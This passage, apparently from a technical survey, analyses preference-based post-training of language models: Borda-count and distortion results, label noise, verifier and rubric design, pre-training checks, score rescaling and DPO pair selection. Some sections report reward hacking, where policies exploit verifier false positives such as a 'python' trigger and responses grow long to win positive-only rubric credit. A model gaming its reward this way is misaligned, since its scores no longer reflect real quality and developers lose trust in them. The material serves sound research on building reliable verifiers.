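Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, using a simplified model of post-training. They assume that pre-training gives a language model a fixed set of $m$ circuits, or ways of producing a response, and that post-training changes only which circuit handles which query. To support this, they cite evidence that base models already show reasoning behaviors and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

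The language model first maps a query to an internal representation, then chooses a circuit from that representation alone. There are far more possible queries than representations, so queries that need different circuits can share a representation, and the model has to treat them alike. Zhao and colleagues give the training algorithm ideal data. For every query and every pair of circuits, a labeler correctly identifies the response with the higher utility, a number for how good the response is.

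This resembles an election in which the circuits are candidates and the queries are voters. The table shows one version of their example, with three queries that the model cannot tell apart. The circuit names and exact utilities are illustrative.

| | Quick circuit | Specialist circuit | Careful circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
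| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Here, first place earns two points and second place earns one. The careful circuit has the highest total utility, but it never comes first, and Borda count chooses the quick circuit.

The example matters for language models because fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model amounts to running a Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of comparisons in which $y$ beats $z$, and suppose that the reward model can give each response any reward at all. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero, which means that

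$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the average rate at which $y$ beats a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. In the table, the quick circuit wins two thirds of its comparisons, the careful circuit half and the specialist a third, and the fitted rewards are in the same order.

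In this example the compromise loses, although Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that tends to favor compromises. The outcome depends on the other candidates. Suppose the model also has two mediocre circuits, which score 0.5 and 0.4 on every query. The careful circuit now has 9 points and the quick circuit 8, so Borda count chooses the careful one. The utilities of the careful and quick circuits have not changed, and there is no reason to choose either of the new ones. A developer who trains on comparisons alone may therefore get a good or a bad result depending on which other responses are in the data. Halpern and colleagues also warn that near-duplicates, such as several paraphrases of one answer, can change the rewards of the other answers.

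### How large the loss can be

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a measure of this kind of failure called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the chosen rule achieves. In the table it is 2.6 divided by 2, or 1.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some utility function for which distortion is at least on the order of $\sqrt m$. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and no labeling errors, as long as queries far outnumber circuits and representations.

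The main idea is visible in the simplest case, a model with 100 circuits that cannot tell any queries apart. The queries are split into ten equal groups, each with a different favorite circuit. An algorithm that sees only the rankings has to decide how often to use each circuit, and it must use at least one of the ten favorites, say circuit 7, no more than 10 percent of the time.

Now suppose the utilities fit the rankings but make this decision as bad as possible. For the group that favors circuit 7, it is worth almost 1 and the other circuits almost nothing. For the remaining groups, every circuit is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. Always using circuit 7 would give an average utility of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$, while the algorithm achieves at most $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$, so distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 circuits and 100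 groups, the same calculation gives about 51.

A real model can tell many queries apart, so Zhao and colleagues assign queries to groups at random. If there are many more queries than distinctions the model can learn, some assignment leaves a similar mix of groups in the representations, however the model sorts the queries. The argument above then applies to each representation. The bound weakens as the model learns to distinguish more queries. A model that could send each query to its own best circuit would need only comparisons, as would a developer in Whitfill and Slocum's proof who could improve both prompts.

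Zhao and colleagues also prove that distortion can be on the order of $m$ when labels are noisy. They assume that circuit $i$ beats circuit $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u$ is the utility, and call this a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores. The choice frequencies depend only on the ratio of two utilities on the same query, so they stay the same if every utility on that query becomes a thousand times smaller. With 100 circuits and 100 groups, suppose that the algorithm uses one group's favorite at most 1 percent of the time, and that utilities are negligible on every other group's queries. The best policy then has an average utility of about 0.01 and the algorithm's policy about 0.0001, a ratio of 100. This bound is larger than the noiseless one because it allows total utility to differ between queries, whereas the square-root bound holds even if the utilities on each query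 sum to one.

A developer could not detect this problem by checking how well the reward model fits. The linear law is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with $\log u$ as the reward, so a reward model can fit the choices perfectly. Training would then maximize the average of $\log u$, and the resulting policy can differ from the one that maximizes the average of $u$.

### When a few scores are enough

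Zhao and colleagues suggest combining comparisons with a small number of scores as a remedy. They cite a voting rule from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) that uses on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions about utilities for $m$ candidates and keeps distortion below a constant, however large $m$ is. This is about 44 questions for 100 circuits and 177 for 10,000, using base 2 and ignoring constant factors.

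These numbers are per voter, which here means per prompt, so the total also grows with the number of prompts. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that on the order of $\log m$ questions per voter guarantee distortion of order $\sqrt m$, which randomized rules can already achieve from rankings alone. One or two scores per prompt may help in practice, but this theory does not guarantee it. The rule also assumes accurate answers, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes by a test suite or fact-checker, even though either can easily provide many scores.

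For pass/fail checks, comparisons can be enough without scores. Suppose every utility is 0 or 1 and a tie counts as half a win for each side. The result of comparing circuits $i$ and $j$ on a query is then exactly $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(u_i-u_j)$. Averaging this over rivals and queries gives a Borda score that rises with the circuit's average utility, so Borda count chooses the best circuit. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO on pairs of right and wrong maths answers did about as well as GRPO. It also explains why Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labelers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. They note that this works only where a coarse notion of success is good enough, which it would not be for a developer who wants to raise the share of supported claims from 0.6 to 0.9.

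### The backtracking experiment

Zhao and colleagues use their theory to explain why preference training has improved reasoning less than training on verifiable rewards has. Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping to recheck or revise an earlier step. In DeepSeek-R1's responses to a small set of reasoning problems, most backtracking served no purpose. A model that cannot tell in advance when a check will find an error has to choose how cautious to be in general. Backtracking then resembles the careful circuit, which is slightly worse on many queries but much better on a few.

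One experiment tested whether preference labels discourage backtracking, using 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten responses to each question. Each pair consisted of two correct responses to the same question, one that backtracked and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro rated the pairs, following either standard labeling instructions or a minimal request to pick the better response. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it preferred each kind of response.

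| Responses compared | Instructions | MATH: direct / backtracking | LiveBench: direct / backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Standard | 78 / 22 | 52 / 41 |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Minimal | 94 / 6 | 70 / 30 |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 72 / 28 | 56 / 44 |
| Shortest of each kind | Minimal | 78 / 22 | 70 / 30 |

The judge clearly preferred direct answers on MATH, and choosing the shortest response of each kind reduced this preference but did not remove it. The LiveBench results under standard instructions are much weaker. Each percentage comes from at most 50 pairs, so a split of 56 to 44 could easily be chance.

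The larger limitation is that both responses in every pair were correct. On a single question, preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. Backtracking helps on questions where the direct answer would have been wrong, and the experiment left these out. It tested queries 1 and 2 in the earlier table but not query 3. A real preference dataset would contain some pairs in which only the backtracking response is correct, and a rater who noticed the error in the other response would choose the correct one. Zhao and colleagues also did not train a model on the labels, so the experiment shows a bias in the judge but not a loss of reasoning ability.

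A verifier, by contrast, would give both correct responses in each of these pairs a score of 1, so it would neither reward nor penalize backtracking when both strategies work. Over many questions, the strategy that is right more often gets the higher average score.

### The cost of a complete ranking

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) argue in *Hybrid Preference Optimization* that learning the exact ranking of all responses to every prompt takes on the order of $|S||A|\log|A|$ comparisons, where $S$ is the set of prompts and $A$ is the set of possible responses. They use this argument to motivate adding rewards to a preference objective.

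The argument comes from sorting theory. There are $|A|!$ possible orders of $|A|$ responses. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Finding the right order for each prompt therefore takes at least $\log_2(|A|!)$ comparisons, which grows as $|A|\log|A|$. The four biographies have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can take five comparisons.

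Badrinath and colleagues contrast this drawback with the fact that a reward function can represent any ranking, for example by giving each response a reward of one divided by its rank. This shows only that a suitable reward function exists. A developer would need to know the ranking before writing the function down.

It is fairer to compare ranking every response with scoring every response, which takes $|S||A|$ evaluations. Ranking takes more comparisons than that by a factor of only about $\log|A|$. For 64 responses to one question, as in the *DeepSeekMath* training, scoring takes 64 evaluations and a complete ranking takes at least 296 comparisons in the worst case. For the $10^{51}$ possible responses of ten tokens, the factor is about 170, but nobody could score that many responses either. The bound therefore shows that the task takes more comparisons than evaluations, but it does not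 show that using comparisons makes the task impossible.

Training does not need a complete ranking, because a model generalizes from the responses it has seen. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that comparisons are enough to find a good response when rewards classify each response as good or bad and the set of possible reward functions is simple enough. A learner first trains on pairs to tell a good response from a bad one, which is harder to learn when the set of possible reward functions is more complex. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidate responses and picks one with the most wins.

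### Inferring strength from noise

Whitfill and Slocum's proof and the square-root bound both assume labels without noise. Real raters disagree, and under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of their choices equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this relationship in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to build an algorithm that compares a new response with a fixed one several times, converts the average result into a reward, and passes the reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their algorithm requests new labels only when the reward functions that fit the earlier labels still give a response different rewards. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy with no more interaction with the environment than if the rewards were available directly.

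In principle this solves the problem of the hospital and the magazine, because their raters would disagree by different amounts on the two prompts, but very small and very large gaps are hard to measure in practice. A gap of 0.2 means 55 percent of raters prefer the better response, and it takes about 400 labels to put that result two standard errors from an even split. A gap of 100 means raters would choose the worse response less than once in $10^{43}$ comparisons. With 400 labels, gaps of 10 and 100 would almost certainly both produce unanimous labels.

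Most datasets have only one label per pair, which is too few to measure how often people prefer one response to the other in any individual pair. Kaufmann and colleagues explain how a reward model can still learn something about preference strength. The loss favors reward gaps that match the true choice probabilities, and neural networks tend to give similar responses similar rewards, so single labels on many similar pairs can work like repeated labels on one pair.

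Their experiments suggest that the effect is real but incomplete. In simulations with known rewards, the gaps that a standard Bradley-Terry model learned correlated with the true gaps. ResponseRank, which also uses a signal of strength to rank the comparisons, matched the standard model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. On a dataset of real text preferences with four annotators per pair, using the annotators' agreement as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Agreement therefore contains information about strength that standard training does not fully extract. Response times did not help, and the gain from asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear was too small to distinguish from chance.

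The developer also has to know how noise depends on the reward gap. Wang and colleagues show that two noise laws can produce the same choice frequencies but different best policies. In their example, raters prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70 percent of the time, the middle to the worst 80 percent, and the best to the worst 90.3 percent. Under a logistic law, the reward gap is 0.847 between the best and middle outcomes and 1.386 between the middle and worst. Under another law, these gaps are 0.2 and 0.3. A gamble with a 61 percent chance of the best outcome and a 39 percent chance of the worst is worse than the middle outcome under the logistic law but better under the other. These two laws give different answers only when the chance of the best outcome is between 60 and about 62 percent.

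Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that an algorithm can learn the best policy without knowing the law, provided that the noise depends only on the difference between two rewards and the comparisons are varied enough. If 70 percent of raters prefer X to Y and 70 percent prefer Y to Z, the reward gap between X and Y must equal the gap between Y and Z whatever the law is, so the gap between X and Z must be twice as large. Enough chains of this kind determine all the rewards up to a common unit and a constant for each prompt, which is the information that Whitfill and Slocum's choice between models requires. The result is consistent with the linear bound, because under the linear law the noise depends on the ratio of two utilities, not their difference.

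A harder problem is that noise may not reflect importance at all. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Conversely, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that an even split among raters may mean that a difference is important but hard to see, rather than small. Raters who do not check facts might prefer C to A for this reason. Neither a known noise law nor Kallus's method corrects this, since both assume that equal gaps produce equal noise.

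Whitfill and Slocum also object to the Bradley-Terry model on statistical grounds. They asked labelers how much they would pay for each improvement, and the answers had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence against the model, because it restricts the noise in judgments of the same pair, not the spread of values across different pairs.

If the labels come from an automatic check that always gives the same result, there is no noise to learn from. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, and the biographies illustrate why. The fact-checker always ranks A above B and B above C. With its actual scores, a policy that always writes B averages 0.90, while one that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.675. The same labels would fit scores of 0.95 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C. Always writing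 B would then average 0.45, and the mixture would be better because it would still average 0.675.

### What the worst cases leave open

The impossibility proofs show that a bad case exists, but not how often it occurs. Zhao and colleagues fix the algorithm's policy first, then choose the utilities that make it perform as badly as possible. Nobody knows how many circuits a real language model has, or whether it divides into circuits in this way, so the square-root bound does not predict a loss for any particular training run. The proofs also measure learning from comparisons against perfect knowledge of utility, while real scores contain errors.

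Comparisons usually mislead only when the size of an improvement is related to which side wins. If M's wins and N's wins are equally large on average, the model that wins on more prompts will usually have the higher total utility. Counting wins fails when one model wins often by a little and the other wins rarely but by a lot, as with the quick and careful circuits. This could plausibly happen when fluency competes with accuracy, because a more engaging style can win many comparisons narrowly, while a serious factual error is rare but does a lot of harm. A developer with an external score can check for this before training by comparing the average score gap in the pairs that each kind of response wins.

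## Building the external score and testing it before training

An external score can supply information that pairwise comparisons leave out, but a badly built one will train the model toward the wrong responses. Most external scores come from one of the checks below.

| Check | Range | Granularity | Cost | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 or 1 | Binary | Almost nothing | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
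| Unit tests | 0 to 1 | One step per test | A short program run | Accepts wrong programs that the tests miss |
| Formatting or length rules | 0 to 1 | One step per rule | Almost nothing | Ignores the content |
| Rubric with a judge model | Up to 1, sometimes below 0 | Often dozens of values | Several calls to a language model | Credits criteria that the response does not meet |
| Classifier probability | 0 to 1 | Continuous | One pass through a model, often a small one | Misplaced confidence, especially on unfamiliar text |

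### Answers, tests, rules and classifiers

An exact-match verifier extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its notation and compares it with a reference answer. The standardizing step can miss harmless differences in format, which leads the verifier to reject correct answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers to maths problems and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of one checker's failures. Another checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent.

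On real model responses, rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99 percent of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but that they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct maths answers and 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, passed 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of those programs to be wrong. Each MBPP problem has three tests, so the share of tests a program passes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

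Checks on formatting and length are the most predictable. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find the explicit constraints in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and turn each one into a small program. The score is the share of these programs that the response passes. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but a response can meet a 200-word limit and still be useless.

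A classifier gives the probability that a response has some property, such as being safe or positive in tone. This probability measures the classifier's confidence, not how strongly the response has the property. A safety classifier may be more certain that a mild insult is unsafe than that subtle but dangerous advice is, so the insult gets the worse score. Developers can also apply a threshold to turn the score into pass or fail. A stricter threshold accepts fewer bad responses but rejects more good ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that, when used as a maths verifier, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

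### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into criteria that a judge, usually a language model, can assess separately. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use this formula for HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

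A rubric for the biographies might look like this, where B is one of the accurate responses and C is the fluent but mostly wrong one.

| Criterion | Weight | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dates | 3 | yes | no |
| Explains the main discovery | 5 | yes | yes |
| Includes a vivid detail | 2 | no | yes |
| Invents an event or quotation | −4 | no | yes |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

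If the judge misses the invented event, C's score rises to 0.7. A response that invents an event and does nothing else scores −0.4. To keep scores between 0 and 1, a developer can subtract the sum of the negative weights from both the numerator and the denominator. B then scores 12/14, or 0.86, and C scores 7/14, or 0.50. Weng and colleagues use only positive credit and allow a verdict of "part", which counts as 0.5.

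Criteria can be faulty even if the judge is accurate. *PReMISE* (2026) checks whether each criterion covers a single behavior, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the available text, gives concrete conditions and makes clear when it applies. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts found that the criterion did not apply in about one in eight pairings of a criterion and a response. In those cases, a judge that must answer yes or no has no right answer to give. Overlapping criteria count the same strength or fault twice. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that criteria with very similar wording received matching verdicts more often than the quality of the response could explain.

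The price of a rubric score depends mainly on the judge. On HealthBench, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, judging one criterion per call, costs $133.20 per 1,000 tasks, while Gemma 4 26B, an open model judging up to three criteria per call, costs $0.45.

### Tests to run before training

The tests need several responses per prompt from the model the developer is about to train, because a verifier's errors depend on the responses it scores. They also need a trusted grader, such as a human expert or a stronger model, to grade at least part of the sample.

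**Agreement with the trusted grader.** Raw agreement can be misleadingly high because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 40 percent of criteria at random will agree 52 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 85 percent agreement in this case becomes a kappa of 0.69. Trusted graders also disagree with each other. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues had three frontier models judge the same 454 criteria, and all three gave the same verdict on only 81.5 percent. A verifier that agrees with one of them 85 percent of the time may therefore be near the practical limit. An average can also hide failures on difficult criteria. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o was correct on only 55.97 percent of the hard subset.

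**False positives and false negatives.** The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Suppose the model answers 10 percent of problems correctly. A verifier that accepts every correct response and 20 percent of wrong ones is right 82 percent of the time, but 64 percent of the responses it rewards are wrong. If the verifier instead rejects every wrong response and 20 percent of correct ones, all the responses it rewards are correct.

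If errors are random, they shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses from 1 to

$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}.$$

Both verifiers in the example have $J=0.8$. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favors wrong answers. Verifiers with the same $J$ can still produce different results. Gupta and Joshi report a coding experiment with $J=0.3$ in which the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

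*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that wrongly accepted responses generally can't be detected from the information available during training, so someone has to audit a sample of accepted responses. Developers can also look for these false positives deliberately, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does by comparing a faulty verifier's decisions on generated responses with those of a stricter one. Tests of judge models should include empty or meaningless responses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" produced average false-positive rates of 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B.

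Crashes and timeouts should be counted separately from wrong verdicts. One of Xin's checkers returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of the rewritten answers, but every verdict it returned was correct. It had trouble reading the answers rather than comparing them, which a combined error rate would not have shown.

**Spread within a prompt.** GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, and such groups can be common. If each response has a 90 percent chance of passing, every response will pass in 43 percent of groups of eight. The spread also has to come from differences between the responses, not from an inconsistent judge. *RubricCraft* (2026) grades the same outputs three times and counts how often the verdict changes. *RAR^2* compares this instability with the variation between responses and keeps a noisy criterion if it still separates the responses strongly.

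**Correlation with length.** A rubric with only positive weights never penalizes extra text, so a longer response has more chances to earn credit. In the legal and finance experiments of Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, average response length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever verifier they used. The researchers could not tell whether the added text was useful. Before training, a developer can measure the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts would mislead, because hard prompts often have both longer answers and lower scores. A more direct test is to pad a few responses with repetition and score them again.

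**Correlation with the preference signal.** The simplest measure is how often the external score is higher for the response that raters preferred. For the four biographies, the factual and preference scores agree on three of the six pairs, which is no better than chance. Agreement near 100 percent would mean that the external score adds little. Low agreement may mean that the score is catching factual errors, which raters often miss, but it can also result from a bad rubric. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the rubric reward, yet two judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. Reading the pairs on which the two signals disagree is the best way to tell a useful score from a bad rubric.

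Passing these tests does not guarantee that the verifier will stay accurate. In the same medical experiments, a judge from the family used for training was compared with a judge from another family. Before training, the first judge accepted answers that the second rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half of them.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

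Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much verifier quality matters. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on rubric scores for medical, legal and finance tasks. They screened 52 judge models, chose 12 to provide rewards, and had three frontier models grade the results. The table shows some results on difficult HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of the verifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of met criteria that it finds.

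| Training verifier | Agreement (F1) | Trained 8B model | Trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Most of the verifiers helped, but LFM2 24B made the smallest model worse, and Qwen3 8B ruined training for both model sizes despite a respectable F1 score. The cheaper Gemma models did at least as well as Grok 4.20. Averaged over all three subjects, the 8B model trained with Gemma 4 26B scored about one point below the best result, and grading cost an estimated 98.8 percent less than with the frontier judges. However, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues picked this verifier after seeing the results, did not train any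 model with the frontier judges, and did not run controlled repeats to measure chance variation.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, which can be written in many equivalent ways. They collected cases in which a rule-based checker, math-verify, disagreed with the model o3. Human annotators settled 168 of these cases, and o3 was right in 94 percent of them. This figure does not measure how often math-verify fails overall, because the sample contains only disagreements.

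The training experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two problem sets, one with mostly numerical answers and one with complex mathematical objects. The table gives the average score over several maths and science benchmarks. The starting model scored 13.31.

| Verifier | Easy-to-check answers | Hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
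| general-verifier (small model trained to check answers) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (general-purpose model) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier changed the result by less than two points when answers were easy to check and by 22 points when they were hard to check. Because o3 graded some of the benchmarks, a bias shared by model-based judges could explain part of the difference. It cannot explain most of it, because the gap was also large on AIME 2024, a competition with whole-number answers. The three models trained on hard-to-check answers scored 5.52, 0.42 and 22.71 on it.

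The two studies are compatible, partly because a verifier that is inexpensive to run can still be accurate. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model, and the far smaller Qwen3-4B agreed with the annotators on 92 percent of the disputed maths answers. A single mistake by the verifier also matters more in maths, where each answer gets one verdict and a mistake reverses the whole reward. The rubrics had 11 to 18 criteria per task on average, so one mistake usually moved the score only a little.

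The kind of error also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and inverted every test result for some groups of responses. With 20 percent of groups inverted, the average score stayed within about one point of training without errors, though a loss of nearly three points was within the uncertainty. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so at a rate $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the true one and keeps the correct sign when $p$ is below one half. Independent errors on individual responses did more harm because they change the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10 percent, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

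Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous than either. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

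This may explain why general-verifier did worse than the rule-based checker on hard answers. About one in six of the answers it accepted in the disputed sample was wrong. Random errors at that rate should only slow learning, but the model performed worse after training than before, as it would if it had learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer can reasonably start with a judge that uses little compute for a rubric with many criteria, but should use a stronger verifier and search thoroughly for false positives when the score is a single verdict on a hard-to-check answer.

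### Rescaling the score

Raw scores come in different units, so developers usually rescale them before training. In fixed-range scaling, the developer chooses a lowest value $a$ and a highest value $b$ in advance and converts each raw score $s$ to $(s-a)/(b-a)$. Weng and colleagues take a judge's overall grade from 0 to 10, divide it by 10, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of gaps between scores and the differences in level between prompts, but clipping discards differences beyond the limits. For example, rubric scores of −0.4 and −0.1 would both become 0. Fixed-range scaling also does not correct for a judge that uses only part of its range. If nearly all grades fall between 7 and 9, nearly all the rescaled scores fall between 0.7 and 0.9, and a second score that uses the full range will have more influence when the developer adds the two.

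A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Calculating it over the whole dataset discards only the original zero point and unit. Calculating it within each group, as GRPO does, also discards the level and spread of the group's scores, which can magnify errors. Suppose eight responses should all score 0.8, but one wrong verdict lowers one score to 0.7. That response gets a z-score of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Weng and colleagues avoid this during training by subtracting only the group mean.

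Quantile scaling replaces a score with the share of comparison responses that score no higher, as QRPO does with responses from the reference model. It limits the effect of extreme scores and gives the same result under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. This is useful for classifiers, whose output can be written as a probability or as log-odds. The table shows z-scores and quantiles, calculated within the group, for four responses that a safety classifier has scored.

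| Probability of being safe | Z-score of probability | Z-score of log-odds | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.990 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.600 | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.020 | −1.58 | −1.43 | 0.25 |

The top two responses are almost tied if the z-score uses probabilities but clearly separated if it uses log-odds, while their quantiles are the same either way. However, quantiles discard the sizes of the gaps. The step from 0.999 to 0.990 counts as much as the step from 0.600 to 0.020, although only the latter separates a doubtful response from one that is almost certainly unsafe. A pass/fail score also still has only two values for each prompt after conversion to quantiles. Quantiles suit scores whose order is more reliable than their size, such as classifier probabilities. For the share of tests passed, a fixed range keeps more of the intended information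 because the size of the score has a clear meaning.

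## Turning scores into preference pairs

The simplest way to train on an external score is to use it to label pairs for DPO. The loss stays the same, so a developer only has to decide which responses to compare and which comparisons to keep.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the external check.
3. Choose one or more pairs per prompt, with the higher-scoring response as $y_w$ and the lower-scoring one as $y_l$.
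4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Repeating the steps with the updated policy makes the training semi-online or online. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical offline version, in which gpt-oss-120b judged four responses per prompt. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. When several responses tied for lowest, the developers used up to two of them as losers.

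### Which pairs to keep

The table shows five rules applied to the four biographies. The first four rules use only the fact-checker. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same gradient weight, so the first update pushes each response up or down in proportion to its wins minus its losses. The last four columns give this push, averaged over the pairs.

| Rule | Surviving pairs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
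| Best against worst | A over D | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One random pair | Any of the six | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Minimum gap of 0.1 | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Pass/fail check, ties dropped | The same four | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fact-checker and raters agree | A over D, B over D, C over D | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −1 |

Pairing the best biography with the worst gives the clearest single label, but it does not discourage C, the fluent biography that is mostly wrong. A random pair has a one in three chance of being A over B or C over D, which each differ by one claim in twenty. Requiring a minimum score gap removes both pairs. This treats A and B as equally good, which is reasonable if the fact-checker can't reliably tell 0.95 from 0.90.

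Requiring both signals to agree does harm here because it removes A over C and B over C, the two pairs in which the fact-checker corrects the raters. The first update then raises C as much as A and B. The rule suits a developer who wants to filter out careless labels, but not one who added the score because raters miss factual errors. Requiring a gap of at least 0.2 on both signals would leave only B over D. Training on that pair would favor B, the best compromise, but still wouldn't discourage C.

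Labels made from scores can be at least as good as direct comparisons. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either score responses one at a time or compare them in pairs, then trained the same 8B model with DPO on each set of labels. The model averaged 43.45 on the benchmarks when trained on labels from individual scores and 41.47 when trained on direct comparisons. The same judge supplied both sets of labels, so this shows only that a model may judge responses more reliably one at a time than in pairs.

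### Large and small score gaps

A large score gap is less likely to be a scoring error, but the loser may be so bad that the policy would rarely write it. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested this trade-off by sampling 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scoring them with a reward model. They picked the highest and lowest scores, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

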